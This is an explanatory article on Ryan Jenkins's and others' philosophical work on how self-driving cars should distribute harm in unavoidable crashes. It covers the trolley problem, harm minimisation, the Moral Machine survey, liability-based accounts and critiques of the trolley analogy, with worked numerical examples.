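# Ryan Jenkins on the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars: Crash Choices, the Trolley Problem and Wider Questions

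## The trolley problem, self-driving cars and Jenkins's work

Ryan Jenkins is a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo who works on the ethics of emerging technology. Since 2016 he has written about self-driving cars, particularly how they should behave when they can no longer avoid a crash. An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself, with no person responsible for steering or braking at the time. Its makers write the instructions for an emergency long before one happens, and those instructions can determine who gets hurt.

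Writers on the ethics of self-driving cars took many of their examples from the trolley problem, a puzzle that moral philosophers have debated since the late 1960s.

### The trolley problem

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, wanted to test a principle that Catholic writers used in arguments about abortion. Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes bring about a harm that she foresees but does not intend, even where it would be wrong to aim at that harm. Foot compared two stories. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, and will kill five workmen on the first or one on the second. In the other, rioters hold five hostages and demand that a judge produce the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him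 executed. In both stories one death would save five people, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

Under the doctrine, the cases differ because the judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver does not need the death of the man on the track, who might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and survive. Foot had once found this sort of argument conclusive, but in the paper she argued instead that negative duties, to refrain from injuring others, are generally stricter than positive duties, to help them. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, would have to injure one man to help five others, which the driver's case does not justify.

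In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a bystander instead of the driver. In her case Bystander at the Switch, the driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley away from five workmen and on to one. If she does nothing, she lets five people die but kills nobody, whereas throwing the switch would kill one. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, she would have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson felt that she may throw it.

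Thomson contrasted this with a case she called Fat Man. Someone is standing on a footbridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley before it reaches five workmen is to push him into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong, though the numbers are the same as at the switch. Her explanation had two parts. First, the bystander at the switch redirects an existing threat, which will kill people anyway, so that it threatens fewer of them. Second, the means she uses do not in themselves wrong anyone. If the trolley somehow missed the lone workman, he would have no complaint, whereas pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be an exemption only for redirecting threats.

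These cases are meant to be compared in pairs. In *The Trolley Problem*, a later essay collection with the same title as Thomson's article, Hallvard Lillehammer explains that the problem is to find a principle that accounts for why most people judge two cases differently when the harms are equal. Philosophers used the pairs to test whether anything besides the number of deaths matters morally, and if so, whether it is intention, the kind of duty at stake or the victim's rights. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, denies that there is any basic difference to explain. Popular accounts often present only a single tragic choice, and the trolley case reached the debate about self-driving cars mostly in this form.

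### Doing and allowing harm

Foot's two kinds of duty correspond roughly to the distinction between doing harm (causing an injury) and allowing harm (failing to prevent one). When the harm is death, this is the distinction between killing and letting die. It is easy to confuse with whether the harm was intended or whether the person moved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives examples of the difference. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed that person unintentionally. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit his fortune intends the death but only allows it. An actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up, so doing does not always require movement.

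Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. James Rachels argued in 1975 that it does not. In one of his cases, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the other, Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour no worse than Jones's. Warren Quinn replied that doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it, and that this can be true even if an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die are equally bad.

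Thomson's bystander case seems to count against Quinn's view, since the bystander seems free to kill one person rather than let five die. Frances Kamm answered with a version in which there are five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, the bystander could choose whether to turn the trolley, but clearly she must not turn it. Kamm's reply is a good one, and it suggests that the distinction still matters in the original case but is outweighed by saving four extra lives. The original case is also less certain than it seems, because Thomson changed her mind about it in 2008. She argued that few people would turn the trolley on to themselves if they could, and that someone unwilling to sacrifice their own life may not sacrifice a stranger's. William FitzPatrick objected that morality cannot demand such an extreme sacrifice, while the reasons for limiting the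 deaths remain.

It is hard to say what counts as merely allowing harm when a machine follows instructions written in advance. Thomson observed that a trolley driver who kills five people by "just sitting there, doing nothing" still drives the trolley into them. A self-driving car that holds its lane and hits five pedestrians resembles that driver, because the car strikes them and somebody chose the instruction to hold the lane. On this reading, the car does harm whichever way it goes, and by Foot's reasoning it should cause the smaller injury.

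A car that takes over from a human driver is closer to the bystander in the trolley problem. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Patrick Lin (2016) imagined a person driving manually who is about to run over five pedestrians. The car's crash-avoidance system takes control, swerves in the only direction it can, and kills one pedestrian. If the system had not intervened, the manufacturer would arguably have let the driver kill five people, but because it did, the manufacturer is responsible for killing one. Lin thought either design was defensible and wanted companies to explain their reasoning beforehand.

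Lin also pointed out that programmers cannot use panic as an excuse. A driver who is startled by an animal, veers into oncoming traffic and kills a family is unlikely to face prosecution for that alone, because nobody expects careful thought in a split second. But a programmer has months to think, so Lin wrote that if a programmer foresaw that her code would kill in such a situation, one could see the result as premeditated homicide, and if she failed to foresee it, as gross negligence.

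### Crash optimisation

Lin, a colleague of Jenkins at Cal Poly, had brought these questions to a wider public in 2014 with an article in *Wired*. It opened with a choice between swerving into a Volvo SUV or a Mini Cooper, which Payne (2014) quoted in *Autonomous vehicles*. Two months later, the robotics site Robohub asked its readers how a car should optimise a crash (*Reader poll*, 2014).

Crash optimisation means programming a car to choose how it crashes, and so who bears the harm, once a crash is unavoidable. Lin's 2016 chapter associates the term with the course of action likely to do the least harm. That rule is more exactly called harm minimisation, and it has the car take the option with the lowest expected total harm. Lin argued that the car can't always just brake or give the wheel back. Hard braking, he wrote, can be dangerous on a wet road or with a tailgater behind, and in some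 simulator experiments distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain their grasp of the situation, whereas a typical accident leaves one or two seconds.

His examples show how easily minimising harm can conflict with other values. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car programmed to minimise harm would hit him. He would be penalised for being careful, and other riders may conclude that they are safer without a helmet. In another example, a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Many people would spare the girl, but the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body for engineers, rules out discrimination by age.

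In a third case, which Lin worked out numerically, a car with one occupant meets a school bus on a cliff road, and there are 30 people in the two vehicles. If each faces an average risk of death *p* in a collision, the expected number of deaths is 30*p*. Driving off the cliff would certainly kill the car's occupant, so it is the less harmful option whenever *p* is greater than 1/30. At a risk of one in three, for example, the collision would kill ten people on average. If the other vehicle is a car with five people in it, the threshold rises to 1/6. At a risk of one in ten, the expected toll of that collision is only 0.6 deaths, and the car should stay on the road. Lin was troubled by the issue of consent, because the car would sacrifice someone who might never have known that it could, whereas a driver may choose to sacrifice herself.

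### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their collaborators opened the Moral Machine, a website that put such dilemmas to the public. Each screen showed a self-driving car about to crash and two possible outcomes, depending on whether it swerved or stayed on course. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, in sessions of 13 dilemmas. The scenes varied nine factors:

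- human beings or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- male or female
- fit or less fit
- high or low social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than 2.3 million people took part, according to the manuscript version. The researchers estimated how much each factor changed the probability that respondents would spare a character, averaging over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. Respondents also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people,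 though less strongly.

The countries fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. All three clusters showed about the same moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally, but individual countries with higher incomes and a firmer rule of law showed a stronger one.

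Rule 9 of the guidelines that a German government ethics commission issued in 2017 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the survey's strongest results. Awad and colleagues said that governments should expect a backlash if they depart from public opinion here, but not that they should follow it. Their respondents were volunteers, so the sample may not represent any country's population. The scenarios also assumed complete certainty about who everyone was and who would die, which the researchers called technologically unrealistic. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) later used 10,000 generated scenarios of the same type to measure how far each language model's nine preferences lay from the human averages.

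### Jenkins and his work on cars

Jenkins began publishing on crash ethics in 2016, a year that Nyholm (2018) called a turning point at the start of his survey of the literature. Jenkins came to the subject from the ethics of war and of autonomous weapons. His university page, Cal Poly's *Ryan Jenkins*, describes him as a full professor and associate director of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which Lin directs. The group dates from 2007 and studies the risks and the ethical and social effects of new technologies, according to Cal Poly's page *Patrick Lin*. Jenkins has also served on two US National Science Foundation grants to study the ethical, legal and social implications of AVs, according to the editors' biographies on the bookseller Abbey's page for *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*.

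| Date | Work | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Essay on how a car should weigh harm in a crash | Jenkins alone |
| September 2016 | *Autonomous Vehicles Ethics & Law*, policy paper for the think tank New America | Jenkins alone |
| October 2016 | "What's the perfect driverless car? It depends who you ask", TEDx talk at Cal Poly | Jenkins alone |
| 2017 | Book chapter on programming cars for crashes | Jenkins alone |
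| 2017 | *Robot Ethics 2.0*, essay collection | Edited with Patrick Lin and Keith Abney |
| 2022 | Journal article combining crash data with ethical theories | Written with Robinson and eight others |
| 2022 | *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, essay collection | Edited with David Černý and Tomáš Hříbek |
| Undated | *Will Autonomous Vehicles Live Up to Their Promise?*, teaching video | Presented by Jenkins |

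New America's policy paper *Autonomous Vehicles Ethics & Law* (2016) covers the release of the cars as well as their behaviour in a crash, and it looks for positions that philosophers, lawyers and manufacturers could all accept. In the video *Will Autonomous Vehicles Live Up to Their Promise?*, part of a technology series by the education project Wireless Philosophy, Jenkins asks who will benefit from the cars and who will bear the burdens. Editing a collection does not commit Jenkins to its contributors' views. In the 2022 book, he wrote the introduction to the second part, on issues beyond the trolley problem, and other authors wrote its chapters.

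## Jenkins's proposals for how a car should crash

Jenkins made his first proposal in *The “good enough” ethical setting for self-driving cars* (2016), a short essay for the Ethics Centre in Australia. He started from the rule of harm minimisation and mostly discussed what goes wrong when a manufacturer tries to follow it.

### The trouble with minimising harm

Jenkins thought it unfair to expect manufacturers to make cars crash ethically if doing so could get them into legal trouble. The law is usually against directly causing harm. Suppose a car steers away from five people and hits one. A judge might reason that the car did harm because it steered into someone. Running over the five would have caused more harm, but the car would not have steered into any of them.

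This legal preference follows the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and Jenkins doubted that the distinction excuses a car that continues straight ahead. He wrote that some philosophers hold people responsible for inaction because it still involves a decision. For example, a doctor may kill a patient by withholding treatment, and a diplomat may offend a foreign dignitary by not shaking her hand. If the law blocks algorithms that would reduce harm, that might be a reason to change the law. Jenkins's examples show that an omission can be wrong, but not that it is as bad as the corresponding act. The doctor also has a duty to her patient that a stranger would not have. His argument about inaction is more convincing for a self-driving car, because staying in the lane is itself a programmed choice.

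Two months later, in his policy paper for New America, Jenkins asked directly whether a car may change the outcome of a crash by redirecting harm. He also asked whether to worry about people killed or injured by a self-driving car who would otherwise have been safe. The one person in the example above is one of them, because nothing threatened him until the car turned.

Even if the law allowed a car to minimise harm, its programmers would have to decide what to minimise, such as the number of people hurt or the severity of their injuries. Jenkins imagined a car that must either hit one person head-on or steer off the road, which would put several others at risk of less serious injuries. He wrote that moral philosophers will disagree about which is better.

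The rule might also require a car to let its own passengers be injured or killed when doing nothing would have kept them safe. Jenkins expected few people to buy such a car, even if they would like everyone else to have one. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated research paper on the same dilemma, describes three goals for manufacturers and regulators that may conflict: consistency, avoiding public outrage and not putting off buyers. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that keeps people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents, so anyone who wants to minimise harm has to take buyers' reluctance seriously. That reluctance does not prove that the rule is morally wrong, however, since people often resist a fair share of a burden.

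Jenkins's last case is a driver who plays "chicken" with a self-driving car, heading straight for it on the wrong side of the road. If the car simply minimises harm, it may have to endanger its own passengers to avoid a crash caused only by the other driver breaking the law. The result is worse if the reckless driver has brought friends, because their lives count too, so each additional friend increases the risk the car's passengers have to take.

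### Legality-adjusted harm minimisation

Jenkins suggested that cars might need "legality-adjusted aggregate harm minimisation" algorithms, in which harm to people who are breaking the law counts for less. He gave no formula, but a simple version would multiply three numbers for each person whom an option puts at risk:

- *p*, the probability of the injury
- *w*, a weight for how bad the injury is
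- *d*, a discount, which is 1 for someone obeying the law and lower for someone breaking it

The car would add up *d* × *p* × *w* for everyone affected and take the option with the lowest total.

Jenkins justified the discount by arguing that people widely believe that lawbreakers are liable to greater harm and deserve a larger share of it, and that it would be unjust to make law-abiding people share the harm equally. He argued that cars would have to reflect these beliefs to be commercially viable. The Moral Machine survey gives this some support, since its respondents moderately preferred to spare people who were crossing legally. But the argument is about what people believe and will buy, and a popular belief about who deserves harm could be mistaken.

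Jenkins admitted that the proposal faced three obstacles, one for each number in the formula. For *p*, engineers would need to predict the path of a crash and how badly it would hurt people, which they could not yet do reliably. For *w*, philosophers would need a reliable way to compare minor injuries with major ones. For *d*, society would have to settle how liable a person becomes by breaking the law. Someone driving slightly over the speed limit may be much less liable than someone playing chicken.

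Jenkins did not expect to find an answer that everybody accepted, so he proposed looking for an overlapping consensus, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement among people who have different reasons for it. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers would narrow the possible algorithms to those that are technically feasible, morally justified and legally defensible. Any proposal would have some counterintuitive results, which is why the title includes "good enough". By this test his own suggestion was not ready in 2016, because engineers could not predict injuries well enough. The legal condition also depends on laws that he says may need to change, so an algorithm that fails the test in one year or country might pass in another.

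Jenkins returned to the subject in "The need for moral algorithms in autonomous vehicles", a chapter in a 2017 collection from the publisher iRights.Media. The Helsinki philosopher Antti Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, sketches a procedure for minimising harm and says that Jenkins's chapter develops a fairly detailed proposal along the same lines. The procedure goes like this:

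1. Sort injuries into perhaps five classes, from death at the top to damage to replaceable property at the bottom.
2. Use data to estimate how likely each class of injury is in each type of collision, given the speed, the angle and the part of the body or vehicle that the car hits.
3. Work out how likely each collision is on every path the car could take.
4. Choose the path in strict order of seriousness. The car first avoids deaths, and only if the risk of death is negligible does it minimise permanent disabilities, and so on down the list.

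A strict order removes the need for numerical weights, but its serious drawback is that any real chance of a death outranks any number of lesser injuries, even lost limbs.

Kauppinen also notes that Jenkins's version has no test for which harms can be weighed against each other. In one of Kauppinen's examples, a driver can either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or cause a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars but hurts nobody. If the car only added up weighted harms, enough wrecked cars could outweigh the arm. Kauppinen thinks the driver should cause the rock slide, because the car owners' claims are too weak to be weighed against the cyclist's, however many owners there are.

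### How the weights decide a case

An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. A self-driving car can't stop in time and has two options. Option A has a 0.5 probability of killing a jaywalker. Option B spares the jaywalker but gives each of four bystanders on the pavement a 0.5 probability of a fracture. The table shows the expected harm under three rules.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | The car takes |
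|---|---|---|---|
| Count the people harmed | 0.5 | 2 | A |
| Weight a death at 100 and a fracture at 5 | 50 | 10 | B |
| Same weights, with the jaywalker's harm at one tenth | 5 | 10 | A |

The probabilities are the same in every row, and only the values change. With these weights, the car switches back to A if the jaywalker's harm counts for less than one fifth of its full value, because 50 × 1/5 = 10. This threshold depends on how much worse a death is than a fracture. If a death is *r* times as bad, the car takes A when the jaywalker's harm counts for less than 4/*r* of its full value. The threshold is one fifth if a death is 20 times as bad, and one twenty-fifth if it is 100 times as bad. If a death is less than four times as bad, the car takes A even without a discount.

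Under the strict order of seriousness, the car takes B, and a discount changes that only if it makes the risk to the jaywalker negligible. Many people might accept a steep discount for the driver playing chicken, but it seems harsh for someone who only crossed in the wrong place. Jenkins's remark about minor speeding suggests he would agree.

### Responsibility for the risk

Kauppinen also thinks that a car should not always minimise harm, but he focuses on who is responsible for creating the risk rather than who is breaking the law. He draws on the ethics of self-defence, especially the work of Jeff McMahan. A person is liable to a harm if, because of something she has done, she has no right against it, so the harm would not wrong her. She can be liable without deserving the harm or even being to blame. Jenkins's essay mentions liability and desert together, whereas Kauppinen's argument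 needs only liability.

Kauppinen compares two accidents. In the first, called Reckless, three young men race each other home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, can't brake in time and can avoid them only by steering on to the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work after lunch. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards Sven, even though that would endanger one person instead of three, because Sven should not have to bear the risk created by the men's fun.

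In Lost Runners, three marathon runners follow misleading signs off the course and jump over a barrier in front of a car. They reasonably believe the road is closed to traffic. Again the driver can avoid them only by steering towards one pedestrian, but this time Kauppinen thinks he should. The runners caused the danger but could not have known it, and their rights are as strong as the pedestrian's.

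Kauppinen derives three conditions for being responsible for a risky situation from such cases. The person must have been in a position to know that her action created a non-negligible risk. She must have had an alternative that would not have placed an unreasonable burden on herself or others. And she must have acted voluntarily. If the men in Reckless had been running from a terrorist attack, they would not meet the second condition. Kauppinen argues that when one party is liable and another is not, whoever controls the vehicle should normally shift the risk to the liable one, and that this takes priority over minimising harm. Kauppinen defends this view with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who could easily have avoided creating the danger has a weaker complaint about bearing it than someone who had no such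 choice.

Kauppinen's account seems fairer than a discount for lawbreaking. A rule based only on legality might treat the runners and the partygoers alike, since both groups are on foot in the path of traffic, but only one group has been reckless. His account is harder to build into a car, though. A camera can often show that a vehicle is on the wrong side of the road, but Kauppinen says that judging recklessness takes "sophisticated mind-reading capabilities", which he thought out of reach for existing and near-future vehicles. As a compromise, he suggests that society could accept some injuries to people who are not liable, if they are rare and the overall benefits are large. Alternatively, humans could take over in areas where collisions with other people are likely, which would spare some innocent people but probably cause more accidents in total.

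Kauppinen wants the distribution of risk to reflect how liable each person is, but his account also leaves open how much risk a given degree of liability justifies. This is much like the question about Jenkins's discount. In the invented example, it is not obvious that a moment's carelessness makes the jaywalker liable to a one-in-two chance of death so that four strangers can avoid fractures.

### Should the user bear more of the risk?

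Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to the people inside the car and reaches a conclusion that buyers will like less. In one example, Jerry maintains his self-driving car and keeps its software up to date. Through freak circumstances, it goes out of control and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside, and either carries a high risk of death.

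Kauppinen considers Jerry liable to a low degree, although he has done nothing wrong, because he chose to use a heavy, fast machine knowing that it might endanger someone. Janey only went to the park, so Kauppinen considers her not liable at all. A human driver in Jerry's position might be allowed to save herself, because morality may let people give their own lives extra weight. The programmer is a third party whose own life is not at stake, so she should direct the risk towards Jerry. Because Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey.

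Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that someone whose self-driving car crashes did nothing different from other users and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may remove blame but not liability, which concerns who should bear an unavoidable burden. He also opposes letting users choose the setting, except where they want to take on more risk or only minor harms are at stake.

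Kauppinen's conditions may exempt more users than his default allows for. A blind person with no other practical way to get to work might have no reasonable alternative to a self-driving car, and so would not be liable on Kauppinen's account. Programming the car to endanger its user would then be unfair to that person. Kauppinen also argues that it is not too demanding to ask users to accept a minute chance of dying to protect an innocent person. That seems right, but Jenkins was worried about sales, and buyers may reject even a fair rule.

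### The search for better numbers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a project on several of these problems under award 1734521. The grant was $556,650 over three years (Webster, 2017, *Asst. Prof. Nicholas Evans to Lead $556,000 Study*). Nicholas Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, led the team, which included Jenkins, the philosopher Heidi Furey, the transport engineer Yuanchang Xie and public health modellers at the company Gryphon Scientific.

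The publisher's biography credits Jenkins with two NSF grants on self-driving cars, but one of them may have been for a project on another subject. Jenkins and Duncan Purves of the University of Florida wrote an NSF-funded report on predictive policing, the use of AI to forecast crime, according to Cal Poly's *Should Police Be Able to Predict Crime?* The University of Florida's *Dr. Purves Awarded NSF Grant to Study Ethics of Predictive Policing* reports that the study received $509,946.

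The car project ran from July 2017 to June 2020 and had two aims, set out in CPS-VO's *Standard Grant*. The researchers wanted to express ethical ways of making decisions as algorithms that programmers could turn into code. They also planned to estimate how those algorithms would affect traffic risks and public health, by modelling how often crashes happen and how badly they injure people under different traffic conditions and with different proportions of self-driving cars on the road. Their model of the health benefits would start from triage, the way medical staff decide whom to treat first when time and resources are short.

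In *Philosophers are building ethical algorithms to help control self-driving cars*, Evans explained the work on algorithms to the journalist Olivia Goldhill. A utilitarian algorithm would value a car's passengers and pedestrians equally. Another theory might give the driver extra value, so that the car could sometimes protect the driver even if other people died. Evans did not take a stand on which theory was right, but hoped the results would help manufacturers and buyers decide. He pointed out that two theories might save the same number of lives, but the people killed might be mostly over 50 with one theory and mostly under 30 with the other. He also worried that if cars always swerve for pedestrians, someone could deliberately step in front of one to harm the driver, a pedestrian version of Jenkins's game of chicken.

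Evans suggested to Webster a rule under which a car approaching a school bus would first discard every option that harms its own passenger, then choose whichever remaining option does the least harm to the bus and the people in it. This is almost the reverse of Kauppinen's default. Taken literally, the rule would let the car cause any number of deaths to spare its passenger a bruise. Evans saw this problem, and said that most people would accept a minor injury to the passenger to prevent serious injuries to 20 or 30 schoolchildren. He still thought the rule was a good starting point for asking how much risk is acceptable.

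That question also comes up in ordinary driving. In *Filling Voids and Fixing Problems in Autonomous Vehicle Algorithms*, Partan reports Evans's example of a self-driving car overtaking a vehicle transport truck on a motorway. The car could move over within its lane to keep its occupants safe, but this might bring it too close to a driver in the third lane. The risk is tiny each time, but Americans drive billions or even trillions of miles a year, so such choices could affect how many people die and who dies.

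*Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2022), published in an engineering journal, presents the project's attempt to combine evidence with moral theory, called the Data-Theories Method. Jenkins, Evans, Furey and Xie were among its ten authors. The team used vehicle crash data to model three scenarios in which a self-driving car faces a risk on the road, and determined what the car could do in each. They then compared what the car should do under different views on partiality, the degree to which someone may favour their own interests.

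The authors offered this as a proof of principle, not a finished guide for manufacturers. They concluded that a self-driving car may sometimes have options that a human driver lacks, so copying even the most ethical human driver would not guarantee that it does the right thing. They also found that understanding a car's choices and their consequences more fully can reduce disagreement between ethical theories and make compromises possible.

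Suppose, in the invented example, that better data put the jaywalker's risk of death at 0.05 instead of 0.5, with everything else the same. With a death weighted at 100, the expected harm of option A would fall from 50 to 5, below the 10 for option B. The car would then choose A whether it counted people or weighted their injuries, and nobody would need to agree on a discount for jaywalking. Someone who puts avoiding deaths strictly first would still choose B, unless they thought a one-in-twenty chance of death was negligible, which can't be determined from crash data.

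## Whether trolley cases help engineers

In his work on crashes, Jenkins assumes that a self-driving car will sometimes have to choose who is harmed. Trolley cases reduce that choice to two options with known results, and critics think this makes them a poor guide to building a car.

### Objections to the analogy

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids published an influential list of differences between trolley cases and self-driving car crashes in 2016, which Hübner and White summarise in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018). Trolley cases leave out moral and legal responsibility, but people in a real crash have obligations and may be liable. In a trolley case one person decides on the spot, whereas many parties settle a car's behaviour in advance and must weigh many more factors. The bystander at the switch also knows the outcome of each option, while a car can only estimate it.

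An engineer's design choice acts as a policy, because it applies to many cases. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, quotes Barbara Fried's observation that readers of trolley cases are rarely asked to consider what happens when their answer becomes a rule for a large number of cases. Such a rule has to account for false alarms, which Thomson's switch case leaves out. As an invented example, suppose a fleet of cars meets ten emergencies a year in which swerving into one person would save five, and its sensors also report 100 false alarms. A rule of always swerving would save 50 people and kill 110, 100 of them because of false alarms. It would save lives overall only if there were fewer than four false alarms for every real emergency.

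Johannes Himmelreich added a political objection in 2018, recounted in Gibea and Uszkai's *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026). A philosopher testing the doctrine of double effect can ignore criminal law. But people who disagree about ethics have to share the roads, so they need rules they can agree on politically, and a philosopher's verdict on a dilemma does not provide that agreement. Himmelreich wanted researchers to study ordinary situations instead, such as a crossing with limited visibility or a left turn across oncoming traffic.

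He also called trolley cases inconsistent. As Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, the objection is that the cases assume someone controls the vehicle and yet cannot avoid a collision. This is the weakest of the objections, because a car that can't stop in time may still be able to steer.

### How a car plans under uncertainty

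Roff's paper, written for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argues that trolley cases misdescribe how driving software works. She thanks Jenkins and Lin, among others, for their feedback. She expected self-driving cars to use a model called a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). A program that plays chess can see the whole board, but a car's sensors have a limited range, other vehicles block its view, and the street changes while the computer is still processing what the sensors picked up. A POMDP deals with this using five elements:

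- states, the situations the car might be in
- actions, the things it can do next
- a belief, which gives each state a probability and changes with every new observation
- rewards or costs for the results of its actions
- a policy, which matches each belief to an action

The best policy produces the highest total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Roff gives the example of a tired academic with a paper to finish. A nap would be pleasant now, but she might oversleep or wake up feeling worse. If she has a coffee, finishes the paper and goes to bed early, she will probably get more sleep overall.

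In an invented example, a car is passing a parked van, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a child is about to run out from behind it. Then a ball rolls into the road. A ball appears half the time when a child is about to follow, and otherwise only once in 10,000 times. The weights are therefore 0.00005 for a child and about 0.0001 for no child, so the estimated probability that a child is coming rises to about one in three.

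Whether the car slows down depends on the penalties its engineers have set. If the penalty for hitting a child is 5,000 times the penalty for slowing down, then before the ball appears, keeping up speed has an expected penalty of 0.5 and slowing down has a penalty of 1, so the car keeps up its speed. Once the ball appears, the expected penalty for keeping up speed rises to about 1,667, and the car brakes. If the engineers had set the figure at 20,000, the expected penalty would have been 2 even before the ball appeared, and the car would slow down for every parked van.

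Roff concluded that a car makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty and never faces one isolated choice with certain results. To teach it an answer to a trolley case, engineers would have to train it on similar cases hundreds or thousands of times and label the right answer themselves. As she put it, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". Philosophers disagree about the right answer, and surveys measure only what people think it is.

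This is a strong argument against copying verdicts from trolley cases into software. It is a less convincing reason to ignore the cases, because somebody has to set the costs. Roff accepts this and wants engineers to be open about the values they choose, but she denies that choosing them leads back to the trolley problem. Yet once the costs include injuries to passengers and pedestrians, engineers must decide whether the two count equally, and trolley cases can help them decide.

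### What the cases are for

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that researchers in machine ethics misuse trolley cases because they misunderstand the purpose of such thought experiments. Even if the cases never happen, comparing them, as Foot and Thomson did, can show which features of a choice matter.

Brian Berkey defends trolley cases in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, his chapter in Jenkins's 2022 book. The chapter is mainly about carmakers' duties. Berkey grants that the best-known cases differ from real programming choices, but he thinks critics make too much of the difference, because it can help to decide what to do when the results are certain before adding risk, and because a philosopher can easily write the risk into the case.

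Berkey does this with a case called Cliffside Road, loosely based on one of Lin's. A bus with a human driver and 30 passengers has swerved into the path of a self-driving car with one occupant. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance that the bus goes over the cliff and kills everyone in it. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its occupant has a 10% risk of death, and the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely. The expected number of deaths is about 28 if the car stays in its lane and at most about 0.4 if it hits the wall. The case answers the objection about certainty, but not the one about politics.

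Hübner and White use the original trolley papers to criticise harm minimisation. They respond to Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argued that nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash. If every position is equally likely, a self-interested person should want the rule that harms the fewest people, because it gives her the best chance of escaping harm. Hübner and White reply that the same reasoning would support John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever the organs would save two or more patients. Most people would live longer under the lottery, but few would accept it.

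They think both the lottery and harm minimisation overlook the difference between people who are involved in a crash and people who are not. A car should not drive into a café to save its occupants, even if fewer people would die. They suggest two ways of drawing the line:

- Following Foot, people are uninvolved if they would be safe were the car to take no action. They have a right not to be harmed, which is stronger than other people's right to be rescued.
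- Following an article that Thomson published in 1976, people are uninvolved if they have a stronger claim to be spared. In her example, five railway workmen know the dangers of the track and receive extra pay for them, while the mayor has invited a picnicker on to the other track and promised him that it is safe.

The two versions classify a driver in the next lane differently. She is uninvolved on Foot's version because she would be safe if the car did not swerve, but involved on Thomson's because she has chosen to enter traffic. Hübner and White do not choose between the versions, although an engineer would have to. They also concede that Foot might see a conflict between two duties not to harm, as in her case of the tram driver, in which case her version would give the bystander no special protection.

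Still, their proposal would be useful to an engineer. A car can follow a rule against driving on to the pavement without predicting anyone's injuries, and other road users can anticipate what it will do. The car could still minimise harm among the people who are involved. Hübner and White add that the pictures commonly used in surveys show everyone on the road or stepping on to it, so respondents never have to consider somebody clearly uninvolved.

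### What engineers choose when a car learns

In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), John Basl and Jeff Behrends, who also have a chapter in the 2022 book, reject the usual arguments on both sides. They agree with Berkey that a trolley case can include legal liability or a switch that works only 80% of the time. Their objection is based on how machine learning works. A person writes each step of a traditional program, but in machine learning, engineers supply examples of good and bad results and the computer produces its own procedure from them. Basl and Behrends compare this to teaching a dog to sit, which people do with treats and repetition because they can't wire its brain by hand.

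They imagine two programmers arguing over how much of the training data should cover unavoidable crashes. One wants to leave crashes out, because they are rare and the car should learn the situations it will usually meet. The other thinks the car must do the right thing in a crash, however rare crashes are. The first replies that too much training on crashes could make the car worse at ordinary driving, and so cause more crashes.

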